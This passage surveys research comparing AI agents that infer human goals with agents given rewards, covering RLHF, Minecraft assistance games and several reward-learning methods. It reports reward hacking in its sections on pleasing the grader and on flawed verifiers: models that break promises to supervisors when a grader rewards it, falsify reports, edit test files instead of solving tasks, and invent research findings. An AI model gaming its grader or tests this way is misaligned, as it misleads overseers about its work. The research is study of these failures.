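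Critics reply that "useful" and "aligned" are nearly the same measurement in this case. A base model that ignores instructions scores badly on both, and training it to follow instructions improves both. The training also maximises people's approval, which the comparison then uses to measure success. Approval is a proxy for the true reward, and people can approve of answers that mislead them.

A real alignment tax might not show up in ratings of ordinary answers. For example, a base model might occasionally write excellent code with a hidden backdoor, while the trained version always writes mediocre code without one. The trained version could get higher ratings on ordinary answers even though its best work had got worse. The choice of test also mattered for DeepSeek's R1, which beat R1-Zero at following instructions but not at olympiad mathematics.

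Critics also distinguish between two parts of preference training. Rewarding helpful answers makes a model more useful, but rewarding refusals makes it less useful to anyone whose request it refuses. The average effect can therefore be positive even if the safety part reduces usefulness. Others object that a model may become both more useful and more polite while the easiest way to build a very powerful system is still unsafe.

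The GPT-4 example is still good evidence for the narrower claim that learning from people's judgements is an effective way to get a model to apply its pretraining knowledge to the user's request. That knowledge is of little use if the model doesn't apply it. Testing whether people end up with more of what they want, beyond what they notice and approve of, requires a measure other than their approval.

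### Learning to please the grader

Supporters of inference can also point to the effects of prolonged RL on rewards that designers supply. A model might learn to do the task, or it might learn to work out what the automated grader checks when scoring its answers and deliver that. Both kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the designers intended, so their scores do not distinguish them.

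*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by changing what a model believes about its grader. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, trained the model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, that described the grader's preferences as fact. Stating those preferences in a prompt might have made the model suspect a test.

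Their first attempts failed. A model that read that the grader likes a certain style of code often concluded that its developers must like it too, so a change in style did not reveal whom it was trying to please. They therefore gave each model two opposed beliefs, for example that the grader wants single quotation marks and OpenAI's leadership wants double ones. A second copy of the model learned the reverse. If R₁ is how often the first copy uses single quotation marks and R₂ is how often the second does, the measure is

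Δ = ln( R₁ / (1 − R₁) ) − ln( R₂ / (1 − R₂) )

A positive Δ means the model sides with the grader. To check the method, they built models that each deliberately served the grader, the user or the leadership. The method mostly identified whom each model served, although on three of four tests the model built to serve users leaned slightly towards the grader.

They then tested four snapshots from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that aimed at capabilities, with no safety training. They trained 36 copies of each snapshot, one for each combination of three coding-style features, six pairs of authorities and two directions. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the grader's influence relative to users, leadership and a fictional EU law grew from the early snapshots to the late ones. Results for pairs without the grader changed little.

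They also tested honesty. The model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and then finds that it cannot finish its task without the tool.

| Snapshot | Breaks the promise if the grader rewards finishing | Breaks the promise if the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In both columns, the leadership wants the opposite of what the grader rewards. This means the late model broke its promise most of the time when it believed that doing so would score well and that its developers objected. Højmark and colleagues found a similar widening on a task that tempts the model to falsify a report.

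This evidence comes from one training run and mostly short coding tasks, and the increase was weak on some of the tests. The documents may also have changed the models in unintended ways, though that would not easily explain why later snapshots responded so differently to the same documents. A similar result came from a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding problems until it learned to edit the test files instead of solving the problems. On one feature of coding style, this version shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. For a second model, Kimi K2.5, the shift rose from 2 to 15 points.

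Unit tests are proxies for working software, although they look like the grounded rewards that Silver and Sutton recommend. An agent can pass them by editing them. A proof checker is much harder to cheat, which is one reason RL has done so well in mathematics.

### Learned rewards can be gamed too

Preference-trained agents also have a grader. In RLHF it is the reward model, which Højmark and colleagues include in their definition. They cite an experiment in which Marks and colleagues (2025) used the same document method to teach a model what reward models prefer, and the model began to act on those preferences. So inferring the reward from people does not by itself stop a model from learning to target what its grader rewards.

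Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the damage in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. A large reward model played the part of the human, and they trained smaller reward models on its choices. They then sampled many answers from a language model and kept the one that the smaller reward model scored highest. The true score followed a curve of the form

R(d) = d × (α − β × d)

where d measures how far the selected answers have moved from the model's usual ones. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, for instance, the true score peaks at 2.5 when d = 5 and falls back to zero at d = 10, while the learned score goes on rising. This is the same rise and fall as in the example of the vacuum robot that ignores the furniture.

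Hadfield-Menell's theorem applies to any fixed incomplete reward, including a reward model that designers have stopped updating. RLHF with a frozen reward model therefore falls under the standard model that Russell criticises. The reward model may still be a more accurate proxy than a handwritten formula, because human comparisons can cover things that nobody thought to write down, but further optimisation can eventually erase this advantage.

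The remaining argument is for agents that stay uncertain about the goal and keep learning about it while they act. Hadfield-Menell identifies updating the objective over time as one theoretical remedy for overoptimisation. An uncertain agent also has a reason to let people correct it or switch it off. *AssistanceZero* (2025), which trains an assistant in Minecraft, argues that assistance games remove incentives for deception that RLHF creates.

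Continued learning has limits. Hadfield-Menell also shows that if a robot's model of a person's preferences leaves out something the person cares about, the robot will keep making mistakes however many orders it observes. An agent that learns from people's behaviour can also influence that behaviour, and Russell lists as an open problem how to keep such an agent from changing people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy.

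## Agents trained on inferred rewards compared with agents given the reward

The most direct way to measure any capability lost by inferring goals is to train two copies of the same agent, giving the reward to one and making the other infer it. AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero differed in too many ways to provide this comparison. Several experiments since 2017 come closer by hiding a task's reward from one agent and then using it to score both.

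### Simulated robots and Atari games

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. One agent received the task's own reward, while the other learned by preference-based RL, using a reward model fitted to people's choices between pairs of one- to two-second video clips. The reward model included a 10% chance that a person answers at random. People kept judging this agent's latest attempts as it trained.

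On the robot tasks, the agent that inferred its reward from 700 comparisons performed nearly as well as the agent given the reward. At three to five seconds each, those comparisons would take a person less than an hour. Wang and colleagues' worst-case bound was 260,000 comparisons for a task with ten features and 100 states.

Christiano and colleagues also replaced the person with a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. After the program had compared 1,400 pairs of clips, the agent that inferred its reward from these comparisons did slightly better than the agent given the true reward. The researchers suggest that the learned reward was easier to learn from because it rewarded behaviour that usually comes just before success.

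In the driving game Enduro, an agent trained on people's choices between clips of play beat an agent trained on the game's score. The game rewards the player for passing other cars, which an agent that moves at random hardly ever does, so at first the score provides almost no feedback. People who compare clips tend to prefer any progress towards passing a car. When practice is limited, learning from inferred goals can therefore produce a more capable agent than learning from the true reward, even though both are judged by the true reward.

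The inferring agent had more trouble with the other Atari games. When it learned from the program's answers, it matched or nearly matched standard RL on BeamRider and Pong. It came close on Seaquest and Qbert but learned more slowly, and it never caught up on Breakout or Space Invaders. Christiano and colleagues also collected 5,500 human comparisons per game, but agents trained on them often did only as well as agents trained on 40% fewer answers from the program. In Qbert, the agent trained on human comparisons never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing to watch.

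The reward model also became unreliable when the agent got all the comparisons at the start of training, because the agent's later behaviour no longer resembled the judged clips. In Pong, an agent trained this way sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and it kept the same rally going indefinitely.

Two features of the experiment favoured the inferring agent. Christiano and colleagues removed the robot tasks' penalties for large torques from the true reward because viewers cannot see torque, though a robot's owner might well care about wear on its motors. One of the researchers also made the comparisons for two of the robot tasks. The results with human judges come from a single training run per task, so luck could explain some of the differences.

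Later work has made better use of each comparison. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* selects batches of questions that are informative together, so several people can answer at once, and reports results competitive with standard RL from a small number of comparisons. But many of these methods have been tested mainly with simulated judges. The main experiments in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) use a program that always prefers the higher-scoring attempt. In tests with a crowd of real people, none of the methods predicted people's choices well, and choosing questions carefully worked no better than choosing them at random.

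People may also disagree with the benchmark. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) reports a robotics study in which, in some comparisons, most of the five volunteers preferred the clip with the lower score, even though the interface displayed the scores. They did so because a movement that scores well can look clumsy. An agent that learned these volunteers' preferences perfectly would still score lower on the benchmark than an agent given the reward, and the difference would be attributed to reward inference.

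### Learning from worked solutions

For language models, the agent given the reward is usually trained by verified-reward RL. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) compares this with R-AIRL, which infers a reward from experts' worked solutions.

R-AIRL alternates between training a language model and training a critic, a second network that learns to tell good solutions from bad ones. The good solutions are the experts' and any of the model's own that reach the expert's final answer. The bad ones are the model's other solutions and expert solutions that Fanconi and colleagues deliberately corrupted, for instance by changing a plus sign to a minus. Because both sets contain the model's writing, the critic cannot separate them by style alone.

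If the critic gives a piece of reasoning probability D of being good, the reward is

r = log( D / (1 − D) )

which is 0 when D is 0.5 and about 2.2 when D is 0.9. The model writes eight solutions to each question, and RL reinforces those that score above the average of the eight. The critic can score only the end of a solution, every fifteenth token, or every token.

Fanconi and colleagues tested three models on GSM8K (school arithmetic problems), MMLU-Pro (ten-option questions in many subjects) and MedReason (medical exam questions). The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly. For the inferred reward, it gives the score for the best of the three versions of the critic.

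| Test | Model | Verified reward | Inferred reward | Imitation | Cost of inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5-7B | 89.0 | 85.8 | 70.1 | 3.2 |
| GSM8K | Llama3.1-8B | 83.3 | 80.6 | 66.6 | 2.7 |
| GSM8K | Qwen3-4B | 91.6 | 90.4 | 76.6 | 1.2 |
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen2.5-7B | 53.5 | 50.6 | 48.1 | 2.9 |
| MMLU-Pro | Llama3.1-8B | 48.4 | 43.3 | 47.2 | 5.1 |
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen3-4B | 57.1 | 55.6 | 53.9 | 1.5 |
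| MedReason | Qwen2.5-7B | 69.2 | 67.6 | 65.4 | 1.6 |
| MedReason | Llama3.1-8B | 82.8 | 77.6 | 79.5 | 5.2 |
| MedReason | Qwen3-4B | 71.8 | 69.3 | 67.4 | 2.5 |

Agents trained on inferred rewards scored an average of 2.9 points lower than agents given the verified reward. Each score is uncertain by about two points either way, so chance could explain some of the individual gaps, but agents given the verified reward scored higher in all nine comparisons. The 2.9-point average also understates the gap because it uses the best of three critics. With a critic that always scores only the end of the solution, the average gap is 3.2 points. A critic that scored every token could fail badly, and with one of these Qwen2.5-7B got only 38.4 on GSM8K.

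The inferring agent also had something close to a verifier. R-AIRL sorts the model's solutions by whether their final answers match the expert's, much as a GSM8K verifier checks them against a stored answer. The experiment therefore mostly measures how much is lost when that information comes through a learned critic. In a separate test on GSM8K with a 3-billion-parameter model, removing this matching rule cut accuracy from 56% to 31%.

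People wrote the GSM8K solutions. Language models wrote the other two sets, although doctors checked the medical one. So for two of the three tests, the goals the agent inferred were at least partly those of other models.

A learned reward can be used to choose among several attempts at a new question, which a verifier that needs the correct answer cannot do. The scores above don't include this advantage. Fanconi and colleagues had each model write 16 solutions and kept the one with the highest inferred reward, which improved on a random choice in 26 of 27 cases. For one version of Qwen3-4B, this raised the MMLU-Pro score from 53.5 to 62.2. The same model trained with verified rewards scored 57.1, but with only one attempt per question.

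### A critic that compares two answers

*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) does not use the agreement rule. In its method, RARO, one language model is both the policy and the critic. The policy answers a question. The critic is given the question, the policy's answer and an expert's answer, reasons about them, and either labels one answer as the expert's or calls a tie.

On maths problems, the policy earns 1 when the critic mistakes its answer for the expert's, 0.6 for a tie and 0 otherwise. The critic earns 1 for picking correctly and 0.55 for a tie, so it does best to call a tie unless it is more than 55% sure. Without ties, a critic facing two equally good answers could only guess, and the policy's reward would be random. After about 150 training steps, the critic was calling a tie about 70% of the time. Half of the critic's training cases came from earlier answers,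 because without them the policy learned to cycle through old tricks that the critic no longer detected.

Cai and colleagues tested RARO on two kinds of problem that a program can check. In Countdown, the model must combine four numbers to make 24, as in 48 / (19 − (11 + 6)). Solutions are easy to check but hard to find. DeepMath is a collection of about 103,000 varied maths problems, for which checking an answer is often as hard as solving the problem. The scores are percentages of correct answers.

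| Task and model size | Before training | Verified reward | RARO | Imitation | Share of the verified gain that RARO achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5 billion parameters | 2.0 | 57.7 | 54.4 | 40.7 | 94% |
| DeepMath, 1.5 billion | 29.6 | 50.9 | 41.3 | 35.7 | 55% |
| DeepMath, 3 billion | 39.4 | 55.8 | 49.1 | 39.0 | 59% |
| DeepMath, 7 billion | 44.2 | 66.2 | 57.5 | 42.3 | 60% |

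Agents trained on inferred rewards score about 3 points lower on Countdown and 7 to 10 points lower on DeepMath than agents given the reward. This fits the idea that inferring the reward hurts performance more when good answers are harder to recognise. That is probably not the whole explanation, because the critic receives the expert's answer alongside the policy's, and on DeepMath the expert's answer is correct. The critic could therefore verify the policy's answer by comparing the two, so some of the shortfall must come from the training process rather than from missing information.

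RARO and verified-reward RL both improve with model size on DeepMath, and Cai and colleagues describe their scaling as similar. The gap between them is 9.6 points for the smallest model, 6.7 for the middle one and 8.7 for the largest, so it does not close as models grow. On Countdown, moving from 1.5 to 3 billion parameters lowered both methods' scores by four or five points. Longer reasoning raised RARO's Countdown score from 33.1% with 256 tokens to 61.3% with 4,096, while imitation stayed at 40.7%.

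The critic can also pick the best of several attempts through a knockout tournament. With 16 attempts, this raised the largest model's DeepMath score to 68.4%, slightly above the 66.2% that verified-reward training achieved with one attempt. But the tournament required 60 extra judgements per question, because the critic judged each of the 15 matches four times. The model trained with verified rewards reached 76.9% when it also had 16 attempts and the best one was chosen using an answer key.

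RARO also needs more computation during training. A training step took 310 seconds instead of 270 on Countdown (15% longer) and 330 instead of 250 on DeepMath (32% longer). RARO needs more steps too, because the critic's judgments become useful only after some training. If both methods stopped at the same early point, the loss in capability would be larger than in the final scores.

Cai and colleagues then applied RARO to writing poems, where no verifier exists. The experts' answers were about 40,000 published poems, each paired with a prompt that GPT-5 wrote for it. GPT-5 also compared the new poems with the originals. It chose the poem by the largest RARO model 25% of the time, compared with 5.9% after imitation training. There is no agent trained on the true reward to compare with, so it is unknown how much of the possible gain RARO achieved. The result also depends on GPT-5's judgments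 alone, and the rewards rose and fell repeatedly during training.

### Inferring the reward from answers alone

Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, gave the judge even less help. In their method, RAL, the judge is a separate language model. It takes a question and a single answer, and estimates the probability that the answer comes from a set of reference answers rather than from the model in training. The model in training receives that probability as its only reward.

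A judge might at first reject wrong products of four-digit numbers because they have too few digits. Once the model gets the length right, the judge has to find increasingly subtle errors, such as a wrong last digit. A model trained to produce answers that the judge can't tell from the reference set can therefore learn to multiply.

Bou and colleagues tested RAL on multiplication, on a version of Countdown in which the model writes its solution to a program file, and on working out a molecule's formula from SMILES, a text notation in which CCO stands for ethanol. They hid the verifier from RAL and used it only for scoring.

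| Task | Verified reward | RAL with a smaller judge | RAL with a larger judge | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 93.8 | 86.1 | 94.9 | 0.5 |
| Countdown in code | 85.8 | 71.8 | 87.8 | 44.9 |
| Molecular formulas | 67.9 | 77.3 | 81.6 | 94.5 |

The larger judge had 4 billion parameters for multiplication and 32 billion for the other two tasks. With this judge, RAL matched the verified reward within the margin of error on the first two tasks and clearly beat it on the third. Bou and colleagues suggest that this is because a verifier gives no guidance when all of a model's attempts at a problem are wrong. A judge can still give a higher score to a formula that is wrong by only one hydrogen atom. Plain imitation beat both methods on the third task, so the task may not have required much reasoning.

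However, Bou and colleagues trained RAL for longer than the agent given the verified reward, because RAL has to learn its reward during training. On multiplication, RAL with the larger judges nearly matched the verified reward after 2,000 steps and matched it after 3,000. On Countdown, RAL with the largest judge took 4,000 steps to overtake it. The reference answers also came from tasks with a right answer, so they showed the goal much more clearly than ordinary human behaviour would.

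Continued learning was as important here as it was for the Pong agent. Bou and colleagues compared RAL with a fixed judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, in a test on writing biomedical abstracts. The model trained with the fixed judge got steadily higher scores from it, but by the end 125 of the model's 128 abstracts were about microplastics in Pacific oysters. The model trained with RAL, whose judge kept learning, wrote varied biomedical abstracts.

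The last test has no verifier. Given the title of a research grant from the US National Institutes of Health, a model with 32 billion parameters wrote an abstract, and evaluators tried to tell it from the real one. People with biomedical training, all of whom held or were working towards a PhD, picked the wrong abstract 55% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They were wrong 44% of the time before the model's RAL training, and 21% to 37% of the time for abstracts by three leading commercial models. Five language models judging the RAL-trained model's abstracts were wrong 35% of the time.

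The model was rewarded for writing something that looked like a real abstract, and real abstracts often report preliminary findings. Because it had only a title to work from, it learned to invent findings. A scientist who wanted help with a grant proposal would not want that, but a judge that sees only the title and the abstract cannot penalise it.

### Adding demonstrations to a flawed verifier

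All of these comparisons treat the verifier as the true reward. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, studied tasks where it covers only part of what people want. Their method, VARL, multiplies the verifier's verdict by a second network's estimate of the probability that the answer comes from a set of demonstrations:

reward = (1 if the answer passes, otherwise 0) × D

One experiment used a version of the Countdown task in which the model could cheat by editing the test file. Models trained only to pass the test cheated more than 96% of the time. Models trained with VARL cheated about 1% of the time, and VARL raised the true success rate from 20% to 60%, nearly as high as training with a test that cannot be edited. The demonstrations came from another AI model, and a tenth of them contained cheating. Cheating still became a sign that an output came from the model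 being trained once it was more common in that model's outputs than in the demonstrations.

Multiplying the two numbers is important because adding them can reward cheating more than honest attempts. Suppose D is 0.5 for an honest answer and 0.05 for a cheating one, and an honest attempt succeeds 20% of the time. If the reward were their sum, an honest attempt would earn 0.2 × 1.5 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.7 on average and cheating would earn 1 + 0.05 = 1.05. With the product, an honest attempt earns 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 on average and cheating earns 1 × 0.05 = 0.05.

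Damani and colleagues also trained models to fix bugs in programs, using 22,000 examples, each with a human-written fix. Models trained only to pass the tests often rewrote the whole program despite instructions not to. VARL raised the success rate from 50% to 65%, about the same as training on the tests alone, and the models trained with it made changes about as small as people's.

These experiments compare learning from inferred goals with training on a reward that people could plausibly write down, as Russell's argument requires. On Countdown with the editable test, the agent that used demonstrations did nearly as well as the agent given the correct reward and far better than the agent given the flawed reward.

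Training on D alone barely improved accuracy in these experiments, which seems to contradict Bou and colleagues' results. Bou's group attributes its success to larger judges and longer training, while Damani and colleagues used a judge that started as a copy of the model being trained. The two groups also trained different models, so the reason their results differ is not settled.

### Gains without any information about the goal

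A small performance gap between agents trained on inferred rewards and agents trained on verified ones doesn't necessarily mean that the former worked out what people wanted. In *Verifier-Free RL for LLMs via Intrinsic Gradient-Norm Reward*, Wen, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained models on maths problems without reference answers, demonstrations or judges. Their method, VIGOR, gives an answer a higher reward if training on it would change the model less. Roughly, it rewards answers that fit what the model already tends to do.

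A 3-billion-parameter model trained on inferred rewards averaged 59.1% on three maths tests, the same as one trained on correct answers. A 7-billion-parameter model averaged 69.8% with inferred rewards and 67.1% with correct answers. Before training, the smaller model averaged 48.3% and the larger one 42.6%. Since the larger model did worse than the smaller one before training, many of its failures at that stage probably had little to do with mathematics.

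Much of the gain from verified-reward RL in such tests may therefore come from getting the model to use skills it already has, as Yue and colleagues argued. A reward that contains no information about the goal can produce the same gain. When an inferred reward does nearly as well as a verified one, it therefore helps to know how well a reward like VIGOR's would have done on the same task before crediting the inference. Of the language-model studies above, only that of Cai and colleagues tested similar rewards, computed from the model's own probabilities for the expert's answer. On DeepMath these scored 4 to 8 points below RARO, so RARO's critic did improve the result.

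### The size of the cost and its limits

On tasks with a verifier, agents that inferred the reward scored between zero and about ten percentage points lower than agents given it, apart from failed training runs. The gap was smallest when the judge could easily recognise a good answer and had enough capacity and time to learn to do so. It was larger on varied mathematics, and sometimes much larger when the judge stopped learning or scored every token. Most of the studies gave the inferring agent more computation, so a comparison with equal computation would be less favourable to it.

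These results come from small models, with at most 8 billion parameters in the comparisons with a verified reward, and some of the tests were school arithmetic. When Fanconi and colleagues tried their method on the AIME competition, Qwen3-4B scored between 2% and 5% with either inferred rewards or imitation, far below the 77.9% that DeepSeek-R1-Zero reached with verified rewards. Comparing scores that low gives little evidence about whether the inferred reward works on hard problems.

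The strongest models also have nobody better to learn from. GPT-5 wrote the Countdown solutions for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Methods like RAL and VARL reward answers that a judge cannot tell from the references, and Damani and colleagues give the score that a perfect judge would assign:

D = p / (p + q)

Here p is how often an answer occurs among the references and q is how often the model gives it. An answer better than any of the references has p = 0 and scores zero, just like a terrible one. Real judges are less strict because they recognise features rather than exact answers. This limit does no harm in multiplication, where the references are perfect, but in research or engineering it could stop a model from improving on the experts it learns from.

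A more capable judge might reduce the loss of capability, since Bou and colleagues found that larger judges consistently learned better rewards. But some of their tasks needed a judge much larger than the model being trained, and a company training its largest model has no larger one to use as the judge.

In almost all of these experiments, the hidden goal was also the same for everyone. The agents could pool thousands of examples to learn what counts as a correct sum, a good poem or a high score. An assistant often has to work out what one particular person wants from a few actions, while the task is under way.

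## A building game in which the assistant does not know the goal

In an assistance game, an assistant has to work out what a person wants while helping with the task. Earlier experiments with such games had fewer than 20 possible goals. In the largest test so far, *AssistanceZero*, Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley trained an assistant to help people build houses in Minecraft. There are about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, and only the human knows which one to build.

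### The task with the goal shown and hidden

The world is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions, each of which is empty or holds one of nine kinds of block. Both players can move, place blocks and break them. This gives over 20,000 possible actions, but few are available at any moment because a player can reach only nearby positions. The houses come from a collection people built in Minecraft, and the researchers tested every assistant on houses that were not used in training.

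The true reward depends on how many blocks still have to change before the house is finished. Each correct change earns 1, each incorrect one loses 1, and both players receive the sum. The assistant can give some kinds of help while knowing little about the goal. For example, it can dig out a foundation once the human has marked its outline, but it cannot add the final decorations without knowing what they are.

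The task is easy for standard RL when the agent can see the goal. PPO (proximal policy optimization) is a common algorithm that adjusts a policy directly from the rewards it earns. When it built alone, it finished 96% of the house within five minutes, while people finished 42%.

Laidlaw and colleagues then used PPO to train an assistant that could not see the goal. Its partner was a simulated human, a neural network that could see the goal and had learned to copy how people build.

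| Assistant | House finished (%) | Blocks the simulated human placed or broke | Part of the house the assistant built (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8 | 200 | – |
| PPO with a memory of earlier steps | 71.6 | 203 | 0.0 |
| PPO without memory | 72.4 | 200 | 2.2 |
| The same, rewarded only for its own blocks | 74.0 | 200 | 3.5 |
| The same, with extra training to place the right block | 74.1 | 191 | 7.2 |
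| AssistanceZero | 79.8 | 158 | 27.0 |

Laidlaw and colleagues tried 21 versions of PPO. The best built 7% of the house, and the worst did more damage than building. The best version also no longer plays the assistance game, because it gets no reward for blocks the human places. The researchers warn that this could be dangerous, since such an assistant may get more reward by stopping the human from placing blocks and placing them itself.

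### Why PPO learned to do nothing

Laidlaw and colleagues think the reward is too noisy for PPO to learn from. Suppose the assistant earns 1 for a correct block and −1 for a wrong one, and 60% of its blocks are correct. Its average reward is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 per block, but individual rewards vary so much that it takes about a hundred blocks for the average to be clearly above zero. The human's good and bad moves also affect the reward, which adds more noise. An agent that can see the goal can choose a correct block and earn 1 every time.

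Early in training the assistant builds nearly at random, and most of what it builds is wrong. The clearest pattern in its rewards is that building loses points, so it stops building.

They also point out that PPO has to learn two things from this one signal: what the house will look like and how to help build it. When they trained the same network to predict the house as well, using the best version of PPO, the share of the house that the assistant built fell from 7.2% to 2.8%. The predictions seem to help only if the assistant also plans with them.

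### Planning with a predicted goal

The AssistanceZero algorithm does this by extending AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero that also mastered chess. AlphaZero's search needs the rules of the game, which determine where each move leads and who wins. In an assistance game the human's next action and the goal are both hidden, so AssistanceZero predicts them. Its neural network reads everything that has happened so far and has four outputs, called heads:

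- the probability with which the assistant should take each action (policy);
- the total reward still to come (value);
- the probability of each kind of block at each position in the finished house (goal);
- the probability of each action the human might take next (human action).

Before each move in training, the program simulates 100 ways the game might continue. At each step of a continuation, it picks the assistant's action a with the highest

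Q(h, a) + c × π(a | h) × √N(h) / (1 + N(h, a))

where h is the history so far, Q is the average result of the continuations that took this action, π is the policy head's probability, N(h, a) counts how often the search has tried the action, N(h) counts all tries from this point, and c is a constant. The second term makes the search try promising actions that it has not yet explored much. The program then draws a human action from the fourth head, updates the blocks and adds the expected reward. If the goal head gives a 70% chance that a position should hold a wooden plank, placing one there counts as 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. When the continuation reaches a new situation, the program adds the value head's estimate of the remaining reward and updates Q for every action on the way there. In the end, the assistant favours the actions that the search tried most often.

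This greatly reduces the noise. The search can use 0.4 immediately, while PPO would have to estimate it from a long series of 1s and −1s.

After each round of practice, the program adjusts the network to reduce the average over all steps of

KL(search ‖ policy) + 0.01 × (value − reward that followed)² − 3 log p(true house) + λ KL(new goal prediction ‖ old one) − log p(human's actual action)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The first two terms train the policy to imitate the search and the value head to predict the score, much as in AlphaGo Zero. The third and fifth train the predictions of the house and of the human. The fourth stops the goal head from fitting itself too closely to the latest houses, and its weight λ rises from 0 to 30 during training. In a smaller test, removing it reduced the assistant's part of the house from 25% to 18%, and an assistant without a memory built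 nothing useful.

The third term uses the true house. Every goal is available in the simulator during training, so the network can learn to infer goals by comparing its predictions with the true ones. The goal is hidden from the assistant only when it acts. This training requires many realistic goals and a simulated human who pursues them.

The assistant trained with AssistanceZero built 27% of the house. It did equally well when the researchers switched off the search after training and used only the policy head, so its advantage over PPO does not come from extra computation while it is helping.

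### Simulated humans and real ones

An assistant learns to suit the simulated human it trains with, so Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight ways of simulating a human. They recorded five people in 18 building sessions, and in half of the sessions an experienced player acted as the assistant. They measured how well each model predicted people's actions and how fast it built alone. The table shows four of the eight models. Its second column gives the probability that each model typically assigned to a person's actual action, converted from the model's prediction score.

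| Simulated human | Typical probability of the person's actual action | House finished after 5 minutes (%) | After 20 minutes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, maximises reward | 1 in 200,000 | 96 | 100 |
| AlphaZero, maximises reward | 1 in 940 | 97 | 100 |
| Copies people | 1 in 6.6 | 17 | 71 |
| Copies people and plans | 1 in 7.2 | 44 | 91 |
| Real people | – | 42 | 95 |

The reward maximisers build far faster than people and in ways people don't. The copying model predicts people's actions best, but its small mistakes add up and it falls behind. The model that matches people in both speed and building style searches for reward while staying close to the actions people tend to take, as the Diplomacy agents trained by Bakhtin and colleagues do.

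The researchers tested each assistant with all eight simulated humans. Assistants trained with reward maximisers did worst, and those trained with planning copiers did best. With the human model in the table's fourth row, AssistanceZero cut the number of blocks the human had to place or break from 245 to 179. The pair finished 92.6% of the house, compared with 90.0% for the human alone.

They compared this assistant with one trained by imitation, as chatbots are in the early stages of their training. The imitating assistant first learned to predict 10,000 simulated building sessions with the goal removed, then learned to copy the experienced player's help. The best version, out of 540 combinations of settings, built 2.9% of the house and saved the human about four blocks.

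Sixteen people then built a house alone, with each of the two trained assistants, and with an expert human assistant who also could not see the goal. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, the imitating assistant's at 1.7 and the expert's at 4.0. They placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than alone. Several were impressed that AssistanceZero learned from corrections. For example, if it had built the walls too high and the person broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

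Laidlaw and colleagues did not test an assistant trained with full RLHF, so the experiment does not show that assistance games beat RLHF. RLHF would have required judges to compare single actions. More than half of an assistant's actions are movements, so judges would often have had to decide whether a step left was more helpful than a step up. The comparison with imitation was also uneven, because the imitating assistant had only nine sessions of expert help to copy, while AssistanceZero practised in simulation for about 8 million steps. All the results come from one game.

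### Missing information and weak algorithms

Some of the loss from hiding the goal would remain under any algorithm. If all 10⁴⁰⁰ houses were equally likely, the human would need more than 90 actions to single one out, because 90 choices among 20,000 actions allow only about 10³⁸⁷ sequences. By then the human would have built a good part of the house. Real houses take fewer actions to identify because walls and roofs follow regular patterns, but the assistant still knows almost nothing about the house at the start.

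Timing also matters in a smaller game in *MindZero* (2026), where a helper watches a person trying to put together two blocks of particular colours. If the helper waits until it is sure of the colours, it has little left to help with, but if it guesses early, it may guess wrong and work against the person.

The Minecraft figures give only an upper limit on the loss from having to infer the goal, because Laidlaw and colleagues did not pair the simulated human with an assistant that knew the goal. No pair can finish more than 100% of a house. In the first table, the pair with the basic PPO assistant finished 71.6%, so hiding the goal lowered completion by at most 28.4 points. The pair with AssistanceZero finished 79.8%, so its loss was at most 20.2 points. AssistanceZero therefore recovered 8.2 points, at least 29% of the loss with PPO.

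This measure ignores how much work the human did. In three minutes, PPO with a visible goal builds 79% of a house and a person builds 25%. At those speeds, an assistant that knew the goal would build about three quarters of the house, while AssistanceZero built about a quarter. Missing information doesn't explain all of that difference, because people found the expert assistant more helpful than AssistanceZero even though it had no more access to the goal. A better algorithm, or more knowledge of how people build houses, might close that part of the gap.

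The agents also trained for different numbers of steps. The published settings imply about 32 million for PPO with the goal visible and 4.9 million for the PPO assistants. This difference probably doesn't explain much of the gap, since AlphaZero with the goal visible finished 97% of a house in five minutes after only 2 million steps. AssistanceZero trained for four times as many steps as AlphaZero and still built much less.

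### Helping without inferring the goal

Digging a foundation helps with almost any house. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, build an assistant entirely around help of this kind. It tries to increase the person's control over what happens next, whatever they want. They call the quantity it maximises effective empowerment:

E = expected sum of γᵗ × I(aₜ ; s⁺ | sₜ)

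Here aₜ is the person's action in state sₜ, and s⁺ is the state at some random later time. The mutual information I measures how much knowing the action helps to predict s⁺. Suppose a person stands in a corridor with four locked doors. Whatever they do, they will still be in the corridor later, so I is zero. If the assistant unlocks the doors and the person is equally likely to go through any of them, I is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. The assistant can do this without knowing which room the person wants.

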